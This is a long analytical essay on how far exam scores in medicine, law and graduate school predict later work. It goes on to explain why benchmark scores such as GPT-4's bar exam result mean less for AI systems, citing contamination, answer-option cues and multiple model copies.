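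Supervisors' leniency at the end of training may be part of the explanation. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* (Chen, Mylod and colleagues, 2025) suggests that programme directors may treat the level that means "ready for unsupervised practice" as a condition of graduating. The study therefore used ratings from six months earlier and compared them with 87,885 patient surveys about 1,349 doctors in their first year of independent work. Doctors with higher communication ratings received the best overall rating from 83.2% of patients, compared with 79.7% for doctors with lower ratings.

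So the ratings contain information, at least about behaviour that supervisors see every day, but it is less clear whether they also predict clinical results. Chen and colleagues describe one study of general surgeons that found no link between combined ratings and deaths or complications, and another that found links for some individual ratings. Diagnostic skill may be harder to observe than manners, since most patients recover or die for reasons that have little to do with any one decision. Each programme also rates its own trainees, while everyone takes the same exam.

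This makes the Nevada result harder to interpret, because bar scores were compared with supervisors' ratings there. If such ratings are a poor guide to whether patients live, their weak relation to bar scores may partly reflect flaws in the ratings.

### Which parts of an exam predict complaints

The studies of deaths use total scores, so they cannot show which questions matter. In *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007) had separate scores for 3,424 doctors in Ontario and Quebec. The doctors had taken a written exam with about 450 multiple-choice questions and about 40 clinical problems, which asked only about those decisions in each case where a mistake could harm the patient. Between 1993 and 1996 they also took a clinical skills exam, in which examiners watched them see 20 people trained to play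 patients.

The researchers then counted the complaints up to 2005 that provincial regulators judged valid. There were 696, and 17.1% of the doctors had at least one. The table gives the difference in complaint rate associated with a score two standard deviations lower, adjusted for sex, specialty, province and country of training.

| Part of the exams | Reliability | Complaint rate |
|---|---|---|
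| Clinical decisions (written) | 0.64 | +51% |
| Communication (observed) | 0.41 | +38% |
| Multiple choice (written) | 0.91 | +25% |
| Problem-solving (clinical skills exam) | 0.54 | +2% |
| History-taking and examination (observed) | 0.66 | −2% |

The multiple-choice score was the most reliable, but it was a weaker predictor than the scores for clinical decisions and communication. The usual correction for imperfect reliability would raise the increase to about 67% for clinical decisions and 65% for communication, but only to 26% for multiple choice. Taking a history from an actor resembles medical practice more than filling in an answer sheet does, yet scores on it had no predictive value, even for complaints about the quality of care. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that the written problems on clinical decisions did better because their designers had chosen the points where doctors tend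 to make mistakes.

The study also found no low threshold of minimum competence above which all doctors were equally safe. Complaints became more common as clinical decision scores fell from 600 to 450, and did not change systematically outside that range. The average doctor scored 525, so differences in scores still mattered well above the average. For communication scores, the study found no threshold at all.

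The sample included 52 doctors who never passed the clinical skills exam but got licences while the new rules were coming in. They could be compared with doctors who passed, which licensing normally prevents. But at the average complaint rate, 52 doctors would have produced only about ten complaints, too few to conclude much about them.

The effects are again modest for any one doctor. Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication had 4.26 valid complaints per 100 years of practice, against 2.51 in the top quarter, a difference of one complaint every 57 years. Tamblyn and colleagues estimate that communication scores in the bottom quarter accounted for 10% of all complaints. A doctor's specialty and province mattered more. Surgeons received 2.4 times as many complaints as medical specialists, and Quebec doctors had about half the rate of Ontario doctors, though the gap between provinces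 may reflect differences between regulators as much as differences between doctors.

### Research by the exam bodies

Most of this research comes from organisations that set the exams. The Sheriff of Sodium notes that people with ties to the National Board of Medical Examiners wrote the Pennsylvania study, that exam fees paid for it, and that nobody else has the scores needed to repeat it. The concern is unconscious bias rather than fraud. The critique cites an experiment in which 29 research teams analysed the same data on whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, and got odds ratios ranging from 0.89 to 2.93.

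The reanalysis by Abulela and colleagues is only a partial check on the original study. It used a different model and reached nearly the same figure, but three of its four authors work for the exam board, two of those three had worked on the original study, and the data remain private.

Gray, too, works for the organisation whose exam did well in the comparison, and the ratings that did badly belong to a different body. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) describes "a straight line" from exam performance to patient outcomes, and quotes Bruce Landon, a co-author at Harvard, as saying that the knowledge "directly translates" into better results. An observational study cannot establish that the knowledge measured by the exam caused those results.

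The finding is more credible because it recurs across different exams, outcomes and countries. University researchers led the Canadian study, although the exam body helped to fund it and supplied some of its authors. Biased modelling alone is unlikely to have produced all of these results, but it could easily have inflated some of them. An outside team with access to the scores and a published analysis plan could resolve much of this uncertainty.

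### Hospitals, patients and colleagues

High scorers may also work in better hospitals. Residency programmes use USMLE scores to choose trainees, so a small early advantage can lead to better training and then to a better job. This matters because hospitals accounted for 12% of the variation in mortality in Pennsylvania and doctors for only 5%.

Gray and colleagues answer this objection well by comparing doctors within the same hospital. Abulela's model allows for differences between hospitals, but its Pennsylvania estimate still relies partly on comparisons across them. In a normal distribution, the averages of the top and bottom quarters are about 2.5 standard deviations apart, so Gray's 8% is roughly 3.3% per standard deviation, little more than half the Pennsylvania figure. Some of the Pennsylvania effect may therefore come from differences between hospitals, though the two studies also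 differ in their exams, patients and time limits.

Sicker patients may still go to particular doctors within a hospital. Both groups adjusted for patients' characteristics, but the original Pennsylvania model may not have adjusted enough. In that model, patients of female doctors had 18% lower odds of death. *The association between physician sex and patient outcomes*, a review that pooled 21 studies, reports a difference of 5%. A model that overstates the effect of one trait of doctors this much may overstate the effects of others. For comparison, the pooled difference is about the same size as the effect of one standard deviation of exam score.

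The Sheriff of Sodium's most basic objection is that these studies attribute a patient's survival to a single doctor, when nurses, specialists and colleagues on other shifts all contribute. *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* also calls this an oversimplification. It is, but it would usually make a real effect harder to detect, because colleagues' influence only adds noise if their skill is unrelated to the doctor's own score. It produces a false effect only if high scorers have better colleagues, and comparing doctors within a hospital removes much of that risk.

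None of these comparisons removes the effect of better training. Even if the scores only reflect good training, they still help a licensing board identify safer doctors. But the comparisons don't show that making the exams harder would save lives.

### Scores and passes

Patients choosing a doctor normally see a certificate rather than a score, and the evidence linking certification to patient outcomes is weaker than the evidence for exam scores. In the Pennsylvania reanalysis, certified doctors' patients had about 13% lower odds of death than uncertified doctors' patients, once the model included exam scores. The difference was not statistically significant, and Abulela and colleagues dropped certification from their final model. ABIM cites earlier studies in which patients with heart attacks and heart failure died less often under certified doctors. But Buscemi, Wang and colleagues (2013),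 in *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, reviewed the research then available and found no strong evidence that certified or recertified internists had better patient outcomes.

### Why medicine shows more than law

Researchers have far more outcomes to count in medicine than in law. Gray's study included nearly 16,000 deaths within seven days of admission over three years, whereas few lawyers are ever publicly disciplined. Death is also a more objective measure than a colleague's opinion, and a death within a week comes soon after the decisions that might have prevented it.

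Medical exams are probably also closer to the work than the bar exam is. A hospitalist sees pneumonia and heart failure all the time, and an exam can test what to do next for a patient with either. Many lawyers specialise, so they rarely use most of the rules they memorised for the bar exam. The Canadian results support this explanation, since the questions about critical decisions predicted complaints better than the general multiple-choice questions did.

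These advantages make even a small effect easier to detect. With hundreds of thousands of patients, researchers can be fairly confident of a difference of three deaths per 1,000. The medical evidence is firmer than the evidence from Nevada, but it does not show that a medical score is more informative about an individual doctor than a bar score is about an individual lawyer.

### The training behind the scores

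The doctors in Gray's study had all finished residency before the researchers began counting patient deaths. In Canada, 93% of candidates took the clinical skills exam in their second or third year of training after medical school. These studies therefore measure how much a score adds to what is known about doctors who have already spent years treating patients under supervision, with seniors to correct them and programmes that could hold them back.

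These findings do not show what a high score would predict in someone who had not completed a residency, which also affects how to interpret AI systems' scores on medical exams. Hospital records cannot show this either, because American doctors must complete a residency before practicing independently. The doctors in Gray's bottom quarter had also completed one, which may partly explain why their patients did almost as well as everyone else's.

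## Qualifying exams, admissions tests and later research

Doctoral students also train for years under supervision, and most universities in the United States and Canada give them a qualifying exam, usually after their courses and before the thesis. This exam comes closer than any other to certifying that someone is ready to do research. Students who pass become candidates for the doctorate and spend their remaining years on research. Those who fail can usually try again, and some leave with a master's degree.

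### What the exam decides

*Standards needed?* (McLaughlin, Morbitzer and colleagues, 2023) describes qualifying exams that include closed-book papers, take-home papers, research proposals, and oral exams in which a committee questions the student about a proposal or a set topic. Many programmes combine a written and an oral part. *Admission predictors for success in a mathematics graduate program* (Ma, Wood and colleagues, 2018) studies a Californian university where mathematics students take two exams chosen from algebra, real analysis and complex analysis. Researchers now also give AI systems exam questions in these subjects.

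A committee of professors decides who passes, and the result depends heavily on its voting rule. Among the universities whose policies McLaughlin and colleagues examined, three require a unanimous vote to pass, five allow one dissenting vote, and four require a majority. If five examiners vote independently and each has an 80% chance of passing a particular student, that student has a 33% chance of passing under the unanimous rule, 74% if one dissent is allowed, and 94% under majority rule.

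Programmes also disagree about what the exam is for. One survey of doctoral programmes in composition and rhetoric found more than 40 stated purposes, and 97% of the programmes did not publicly explain how they assessed the exam. A licensing board, by contrast, is expected to base its exam on a study of what practitioners do.

McLaughlin and colleagues searched publications going back to the 1960s and found no study linking qualifying exams to what people do after graduating. The closest was a small study of an education doctorate, in which exam scores correlated weakly with finishing the degree. Completion is a flawed measure of the exam's validity because students who permanently fail the exam cannot finish, so even an exam that failed people at random would correlate with completion.

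The rest of the evidence is mostly indirect and comes from the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), which many American programmes have used to choose students. The GRE has general tests of verbal reasoning, quantitative reasoning and writing, and separate subject tests in fields such as physics. GRE results can show whether a timed test of reasoning or knowledge predicts research performance at all, but not what a qualifying exam adds after two years of courses, because students take the GRE before graduate school.

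### Test scores and letters in biomedical programmes

Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School*, followed 683 students who entered Vanderbilt University's biomedical programme between 2003 and 2011, and analysed the 495 with complete admissions records. Of these, 88% passed the qualifying exam. GRE scores did not predict who passed, who graduated or how many first-author papers a graduate had published, but they did predict grades. A student who scored one standard deviation higher on the quantitative test earned first-semester grades 0.16 standard deviations higher, after adjustment for the other admissions information.

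The null result for graduation rules out a large benefit from higher quantitative scores, but not a small one. For each standard deviation increase in score, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 percentage points less likely to graduate to 3 points more likely. The publication counts came from only 271 people, all of whom had finished the degree and answered an exit survey, so they leave out everyone who failed the qualifying exam or dropped out.

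Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017), in *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, studied all 280 students who entered a similar programme at the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010. They grouped the students by publications and compared their applications. GRE scores, undergraduate grades and months of research experience did not differ between the groups, but the ratings that came with recommendation letters did. Each applicant's three recommenders chose among five descriptions, from "Exceptional" to "Below Average". Students with the best ratings later published an average of 1.92 first-author papers, compared with about 1.14 for students in the two lowest-rated groups.

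This difference is useful, but the groups overlap heavily. Their averages imply that the ratings explain only about 5% or 6% of the variation in first-author papers. Students with three or more first-author papers had significantly better ratings than those who were only middle authors, but not significantly better ratings than those with no papers. The ratings also did not significantly predict who finished the degree or how fast.

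The North Carolina result is roughly the reverse of the hospital studies, where exam scores predicted deaths and supervisors' ratings did not. One likely reason is that most of the North Carolina recommenders had watched the applicant do research, and publication counts also reflect research. Strong letters may also help a student join a more productive laboratory. Each applicant had half-hour interviews with about five professors, and these had no predictive value. That is slight evidence against oral exams, though applicants who interviewed badly may not have been admitted and so would be missing from the data.

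### Who is missing from the data

Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones (2001), in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations*, reached a more favourable conclusion from far more data, with 6,589 correlations from 1,753 samples covering 82,659 students. After correcting for range restriction and unreliable criteria, they found that GRE scores predicted graduate grades, faculty ratings, scores on comprehensive exams (another name for qualifying exams) and how often a student's publications were cited. Subject tests tended to predict better than the general tests. GRE scores also correlated positively, on average, with finishing a degree and with the number of papers, but these correlations varied so much that the true correlation could be zero in some settings.

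Kuncel and colleagues expected this pattern. A test measures what people can do when they try their hardest for a few hours, while a publication count also depends on whether they want to do research and will persist through rejections. Their explanation fits the Vanderbilt results, where the GRE predicted how well students did in courses but not how many papers they published.

Selection also explains some of the disagreement. Petersen, Erenrich and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-institutional study of GRE scores as predictors of STEM PhD degree completion*, found that men who left doctoral programmes in science and engineering had higher GRE scores than men who finished. *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* gives the average quantitative scores as 742 for those who left and 723 for those who finished, out of 800, but criticises the comparison because almost nobody in these selective universities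 had a low score. Such data cannot show how low scorers would have done. The range was even narrower among the mathematics students at the Californian university, half of whom scored within two points of the highest quantitative score.

*The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability* (Sealy, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) examines 32 students from underrepresented groups whom Vanderbilt admitted without considering their GRE scores, which ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile. Of these, 28 earned a PhD, and they published a median of two first-author papers, the same as 209 students admitted in the usual way. This is close to the comparison that mandatory licensing prevents, because a strict GRE cut-off would have excluded many of these students.

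Sealy and colleagues also maintain that their data rule out even a mild relation between scores and papers within the group, but their sample is too small and their 95% intervals too wide to support this. A quantitative score 20 percentile points higher went with 15% more papers, with an interval from 5% fewer to 39% more. At the upper end of that interval, a student at the 90th percentile would publish 2.7 times as many papers as one at the 30th. The committee had also chosen these students carefully, using letters, personal statements and interviews. Their success shows that people with low scores and other strengths can do well, but it doesn't show that low scores are meaningless.

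### The dispute over physics

The same problem is central to a debate about physics PhD admissions. For *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups*, Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2019) collected the records of 3,962 students in 24 American programmes, about one in eight of those who started a physics PhD between 2000 and 2010. They used undergraduate grades, three GRE scores, demographic characteristics and the programme's rank to model a student's chance of finishing.

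Miller and colleagues found that the physics subject test did not significantly predict who finished the degree in any of their four analyses, while the quantitative test did in two. Among American students, women at the 90th percentile of quantitative scores were 12 percentage points more likely to finish than women at the 10th, and the same gap for men was 9 points. For the physics test, the gap was 7 points for both women and men. Miller and colleagues concluded that below-average scores do not imply a below-average chance of earning the degree.

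Weissman (2019), in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, objected that the two tests overlap, so a model that includes both splits their shared predictive power and makes each look weak. If a model predicted height from left and right shoe sizes, neither size would look significant, but discarding both would be a mistake.

Weissman therefore combined the scores. The coefficients for all students were 0.003 per percentile for the physics test (standard error 0.002) and 0.013 for the quantitative test (0.004). Physics scores were spread about 1.5 times as widely, so giving the tests equal weight produces a combined coefficient of $0.003 + 0.013/1.5 \approx 0.012$. The errors in the two estimates are negatively correlated, at −0.42, which makes the sum more precise than it would otherwise be:

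$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{0.002^2 + \left(\frac{0.004}{1.5}\right)^2 - 2(0.42)(0.002)\left(\frac{0.004}{1.5}\right)} \approx 0.0026.$$

The combined effect is about 4.5 standard errors from zero, and two is usually enough for statistical significance. Weissman estimates that for American students, moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile roughly doubles the odds of finishing, which would raise a 60% chance to about 75%.

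The other main objection concerns programme rank. A student with low scores who gets into a highly ranked programme probably had other strengths, such as excellent letters or research experience. Among students in similarly ranked programmes, low scorers will therefore tend to have strengths that the model does not include, and these hide the disadvantage of a low score.

This effect can be large. Suppose test scores and all other strengths are independent, equally important and normally distributed, and that programmes admit everyone whose total is above average. Among those admitted, scores and other strengths then have a correlation of

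$$-\frac{1}{\pi - 1} \approx -0.47,$$

although they are unrelated among applicants. The usual correction for range restriction assumes selection on the test alone, so it does not remove this distortion.

The model should include programme rank if highly ranked programmes make it easier to finish, for example because they have more money to support students. Miller and colleagues mention this possibility but say their data cannot distinguish it from those programmes selecting better students. According to Weissman, their published reply made the problem worse by adjusting for each programme instead of for rank, and still found a nearly significant effect for the physics test alone (p = 0.06).

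Weissman's first objection seems decisive because it relies only on the published figures and some arithmetic. The second is plausible, but judging how much it matters requires results from a model that leaves out rank, and Miller's team had not released those results when Weissman wrote. Even on Weissman's figures, neither the GRE nor undergraduate grades predict completion very well.

### Economists 17 years after applying

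Grove and Wu (2007), in *The Search for Economics Talent*, studied all 344 people who applied to one of the top five American economics programmes in 1989. Unusually, this included the applicants it rejected. In 2006 they looked for the applicants' doctorates and publications, and found that two-thirds had earned a PhD in economics or a related field somewhere.

In Grove and Wu's study, the test did predict research. A quantitative score 50 points higher was associated with an 8-percentage-point higher chance of earning a PhD and, among those who earned one, a 7-percentage-point higher chance of publishing at least one journal article. For students with a well-known economist as a recommender, those chances were 24 and 23 percentage points higher. Grove and Wu did not have the letters, so they could not test whether their content predicted research. A well-known recommender may be a sign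 of talent, but also of having studied in the right place and met the right people.

The admissions committee's ratings significantly predicted whether an economist published in one of the four leading journals, but test scores and famous recommenders did not. Two committee members had scored each application out of 9, and applicants whose total was one standard deviation higher were 9 percentage points more likely to publish in those journals. The committee had seen transcripts and read the letters, so it may have noticed promise that test scores and recommenders' fame did not reflect. Its ratings presumably also influenced who got into the department, and training there could have helped people publish in the best journals. Only 31 of the 174 economists in this part of the analysis had published in one, too few to rule out a moderate effect of test scores.

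### How much of a publication count is luck

The economists had many years to publish, while the biomedical studies counted papers from graduate school. This difference probably matters more than it seems. If everyone published at random with the same underlying rate, the variance of the paper counts would equal their average. Only variance beyond that suggests lasting differences between people, which are all a test could predict.

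| Group | Average papers | Variance | Share of variance beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt graduates (first-author) | 1.79 | 1.21 | None |
| North Carolina students (first-author) | 1.45 | 1.96 | 26% |
| Economists with a PhD | 4.55 | 36.1 | 87% |

Vanderbilt graduates' paper counts varied less than chance alone would produce. Most of the university's biomedical programmes expect one first-author paper before graduation, which probably pulls students towards similar totals. Even a perfect measure of research talent might have failed to predict these counts, so the GRE's failure to do so is weak evidence against the test. At North Carolina, a perfect predictor would have reached a correlation of only about 0.51.

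The calculation is rough, because one project can produce several papers at once, which exaggerates the lasting differences among the economists, and because some of the real differences reflect who stayed in academic research. Still, it is a good reason to trust the longer follow-up more.

Studies of exceptional people need a harder test as well as a longer follow-up. The economics applicants averaged 742 out of 800 on the quantitative GRE, so the test had little room to distinguish the excellent from the very good. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, has six difficult problems that require written proofs, and scores vary widely even among the world's best young mathematicians. The economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule found that contestants with higher scores produced more mathematics as adults. An exam can therefore predict research among highly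 selected people if it is hard enough to separate them. Mathematics may be a favourable case, since proving things is a large part of the job, and success at the Olympiad may itself create opportunities.

### An exam built from a research project

A department can also make the exam more like research. DelSole and Dirmeyer (2024), in *Fixing the PhD qualifying exam*, describe how their department of atmospheric, oceanic and Earth sciences at George Mason University abandoned its traditional written and oral exam. The department had found the exam uninformative because students' grades usually predicted the results. Some students who had passed every course still struggled to complete a thesis, so the department wanted another way to identify them early.

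The replacement is a 16-week course, usually in a student's second year, built around an idea for a research paper. The student presents the idea for 15 minutes to half the department's professors, who then ask questions for 75 minutes. About four weeks later the student presents a revised version to the other half, who have not discussed the student with the first group. After each meeting, every professor gives written comments on the student's knowledge of the literature, understanding of the scientific problem, quantitative analysis and communication.

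At the end of the course, the student submits a nearly finished manuscript or a proposal containing original research, and gives a longer talk to everyone. The professors then discuss the student's work and usually reach a consensus. They do not average marks, and outstanding work in one area can outweigh weaknesses in another. They also consider how well the student responded to criticism. Often, students who fail cannot explain their own calculations, do not know their data well enough, or cannot say how the work would answer the question.

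Advisers may suggest topics and help diagnose problems, but they should not write the student's code or any text that could go into the submission. The student must also defend the work alone. DelSole and Dirmeyer warn that without these limits, the department would be evaluating the adviser.

The new exam tests several things that the old one could not, including whether a student can choose a question and change a plan that isn't working. But it takes a lot of faculty time. The department has a dozen professors, so the two panel meetings alone take about 18 hours of their time per student, not counting the time spent reading the manuscript. Each student also still completes only one project, on a topic close to their adviser's work, so a good result may not mean the student will do well on the next project.

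DelSole and Dirmeyer report that students gain confidence and typically finish their first paper sooner, but they give no figures. With three to six new students a year, the department would have examined perhaps 15 to 30 people in five years, too few to show whether the new exam predicts research better than the old one. The exam's two panels currently give comments but no grades. If each panel recorded a provisional pass or fail before the final discussion, the department could learn sooner how often two independent groups of experts agree about the same student.

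## Why a passing score means something different for an AI system

Exam scores in law, medicine and graduate school modestly predict later work, but those test-takers had all studied for years and had not seen most of the questions before, and each score applied only to the person who earned it. An AI system can earn the same score without meeting any of these conditions.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

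In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Examination, and placed that score around the top 10% of test takers. Forbes reported in a headline that GPT-4 had beaten 90% of the people trying to pass the bar. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites that headline as an example of journalists repeating benchmark scores.

Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, re-examined the percentile in a 2024 paper. The 90th-percentile figure seemed to be based on February sittings of the exam, when many candidates have already failed once. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 was at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays among first-time takers, and at about the 48th overall and the 15th on the essays among people who passed.

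Even after that correction, GPT-4 had a passing score. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) quotes an objection from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day." This is equally true of human lawyers, whom states license partly on their answers to such questions. If a pass means less for a model, the reason must be some difference between the model and human examinees.

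### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a name for the condition that a score means the same thing in two populations: measurement invariance. If $X$ is the score, $\theta$ the ability the test is meant to measure and $g$ the population, the condition is

$$P(X = x \mid \theta, g) = P(X = x \mid \theta).$$

In words, examinees of equal ability have the same chance of each score, whichever population they come from. A simple model shows how this can fail. Write the score as

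$$X = \tau_g + \lambda_g\,\theta + \varepsilon,$$

where $\lambda_g$ is the number of points that each unit of ability adds, $\tau_g$ is the expected score at $\theta = 0$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Suppose a standard deviation of ability adds ten points for people and models alike, but models gain five extra points from clues in the answer options. A model that scores 75 is then half a standard deviation less able than a person who scores 75.

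Answer options seem to help models. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) attributes most of the accuracy of the models it tested on multiple-choice medical questions to exploiting the options. When GPT-4o and resident physicians had to question a simulated patient and had no options to choose from, GPT-4o correctly diagnosed 17 of 60 difficult cases and the physicians averaged 29. People also guess from the options, so the scores are misleading only to the extent that models gain more from this than people do.

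The exam format can distort scores in other ways. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that OpenAI's consumer health tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) replied that the test made the tool choose a lettered answer and did not let it ask clarifying questions, which is not how patients use a chatbot. They gave several leading models similar cases in exam form and as ordinary patient messages, and found that the format changed the scores.

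Some exam questions are designed around human limits. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not show that a model can solve the same problems with larger numbers.

To test for invariance, researchers can compare people and models with the same total score and check whether they are equally likely to get each question right. But even a test that passes this check might not predict the same job performance in both groups. Suppose performance is $Y = a_g + b_g X + e$, where $X$ is the exam score, $g$ is the group, and $e$ is the error. The studies of doctors and lawyers estimate $a$ and $b$ for people who have finished their training. Applying those estimates to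 a model assumes that $a$ and $b$ are the same for models, which researchers cannot establish from exam scores alone.

### Questions the examinee has seen before

Exam boards keep live questions secret, so a right answer usually means that the candidate could answer similar questions too. Contamination breaks that link. It is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data or within its reach during the test. If a model has memorised a share $c$ of the questions and would get a share $p$ of new ones right, its expected score is

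$$S = c + (1 - c)\,p.$$

A model that has memorised 30% of the questions and can answer 60% of new ones scores 72%, the same as a model that has memorised none and can answer 72% of new ones.

Roig describes a clear case that Narayanan and Kapoor found on Codeforces, a programming contest site. GPT-4 could regularly solve easy problems added before 5 September 2021, but none of the easy problems they tried from after that date. Outsiders can seldom run such a check because they do not know what a model trained on. According to Roig, Zhang and colleagues examined 30 prominent language models in October 2024 and found that only nine came with information about overlap between training and test data.

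Developers may also have access to a test before their models take it. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and cited its o3 model's results as evidence of a breakthrough. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI and the test's creator, Epoch AI, had kept their partnership secret until then, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise, but no licensing board would let a candidate fund an exam and hold a copy before taking it.

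A developer can also train a model on problems that closely resemble a benchmark without using the benchmark itself. Human candidates do much the same with past papers and cramming courses. The difference is scale, since a model can practise on far more examples than a student could read in a lifetime.

### What people learn while studying

People learn slowly what they need to pass a medical board exam, and most do much of that learning on hospital wards. A person's high score is therefore evidence of supervised experience, even though the exam tests little of it. A language model can learn the same facts from text alone, so its score is not evidence of such experience.

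*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that scientific text leaves out two kinds of knowledge that working scientists have. One is practical, such as knowing which published recipe for a battery material tends to leave impurities. The other is knowledge of failed experiments, which laboratories rarely publish. An exam on the literature can stand in for a test of both when the candidate is a chemist, who has usually gained them while learning the literature, but not when it is a model, which can learn the literature without them.

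Bisht and colleagues conclude that more training on the same kind of text will not fill this gap, but one of their own examples suggests that other data could. A machine-learning model trained on unpublished failed syntheses was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. Models can learn the missing knowledge if laboratories record it, but a score on published facts does not show whether a model has learned it.

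Tests on medical tasks suggest that models' abilities are uneven in ways an exam score doesn't show. Researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, all of them named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But they failed more than 80% of the time to produce an adequate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor should consider while information is still scarce. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), which rates whole consultations, GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, 3.76, but its scores on eight skills ranged from 2.48 to 4.99. Models generally did better at communicating than at clinical reasoning and treatment.

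Human doctors' skills are uneven too, and in Canada their scores for taking a patient's history did not predict complaints against them. But a trainee who could name a disease only after seeing all the test results would struggle in residency, while users may be the first to notice the same weakness in a model.

### Models that knew the answers

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested whether a model's medical knowledge reaches the people who consult it. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine themselves in medical scenarios, such as having a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers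 randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Each group gave 600 responses.

The models did well when they received the full scenarios directly. They did worse when they had to learn the facts from a participant.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right action alone |
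|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher. They chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group.

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important facts. The models' replies included an average of 2.21 possible conditions, only 34% of which were relevant, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the relevant ones. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the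 other to lie down in a dark room.

Contamination cannot explain the gap, because doctors wrote the scenarios for the study and the models still recognised the conditions. The models had the knowledge, but an exam does not test whether an examinee can draw out what a worried person forgets to mention. Bean and colleagues also scored the models on 236 questions in the style of the American licensing exam, matched to the scenarios. These scores had little relation to how participants did, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while participants succeeded less than 20% of the time. With three models and ten scenarios, there were only 30 pairs to compare, so the study could have missed a moderate correlation. It is much better evidence that a high score does not guarantee good results than that scores and results are unrelated.

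Simulated patients were an inadequate substitute for people. When another model played the participant, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, and it did well in different scenarios than people did.

Participants were pretending to be ill, and all three models are now old. *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (Flashman, November 2026) still described the trial as the largest published user study of its kind. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial comparing an AI chatbot with internet search, lists 6,360 participants, nearly five times as many as the earlier trial, and a completion date of July 2025. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* describes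 another trial, now recruiting, of a structured interface meant to help people share their symptoms and interpret the advice. Until researchers repeat the comparison with current models, it is unclear how much of the gap remains.

The result also depends on who is using the model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with access to a model found the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students know which symptoms matter and can judge the model's suggestions, so they have some of the knowledge that members of the public lacked. A research agent that helps an experienced scientist may not help much when the user cannot check its work.

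### Replacements and copies

A doctor who passes an exam has much the same abilities a year later, apart from some forgetting. Developers replace models within months, and the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, can change even more often. New versions are usually better, but not at everything. Roig tested 35 model configurations on office tasks such as searching files and querying databases, and found that Llama 4 and Qwen 3 did not always beat the versions they replaced.

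Changing the scaffold may matter less. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis in which the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in agents' success and the scaffold for 1.5%. Those shares depend on which models and scaffolds the analysis compared, and a scaffold that gives an agent a new tool could matter far more.

It would be fraud for a law graduate to have other people sit parts of the bar exam, but the scores reported for an AI system sometimes come from different versions of it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the company used different versions of Llama 4 for different benchmarks to get better results.

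Licensing also assumes that practitioners' mistakes are mostly independent of each other. If an exam wrongly passes 5% of unfit candidates, 1,000 unfit applicants will produce about 50 unfit practitioners. If the applicants are 1,000 copies of one unfit model and a single exam decides for all of them, there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 pass and a 95% chance that none do, so the average is the same but the worst case is far worse.

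A second copy of an AI system is also a poor check on the first. On *Unsatz*, GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of the problems and repeated its first outcome 78% of the time. If its success rate was the same on both attempts, it failed and then solved 11% of the problems, solved and then failed another 11%, and failed 29% twice. It would have failed 16% twice if the attempts had been independent. That is too strict a standard, because some problems are hard for everyone and two human scientists would also share some failures. Still, the second attempt solved only about a quarter of the problems that the first had failed.

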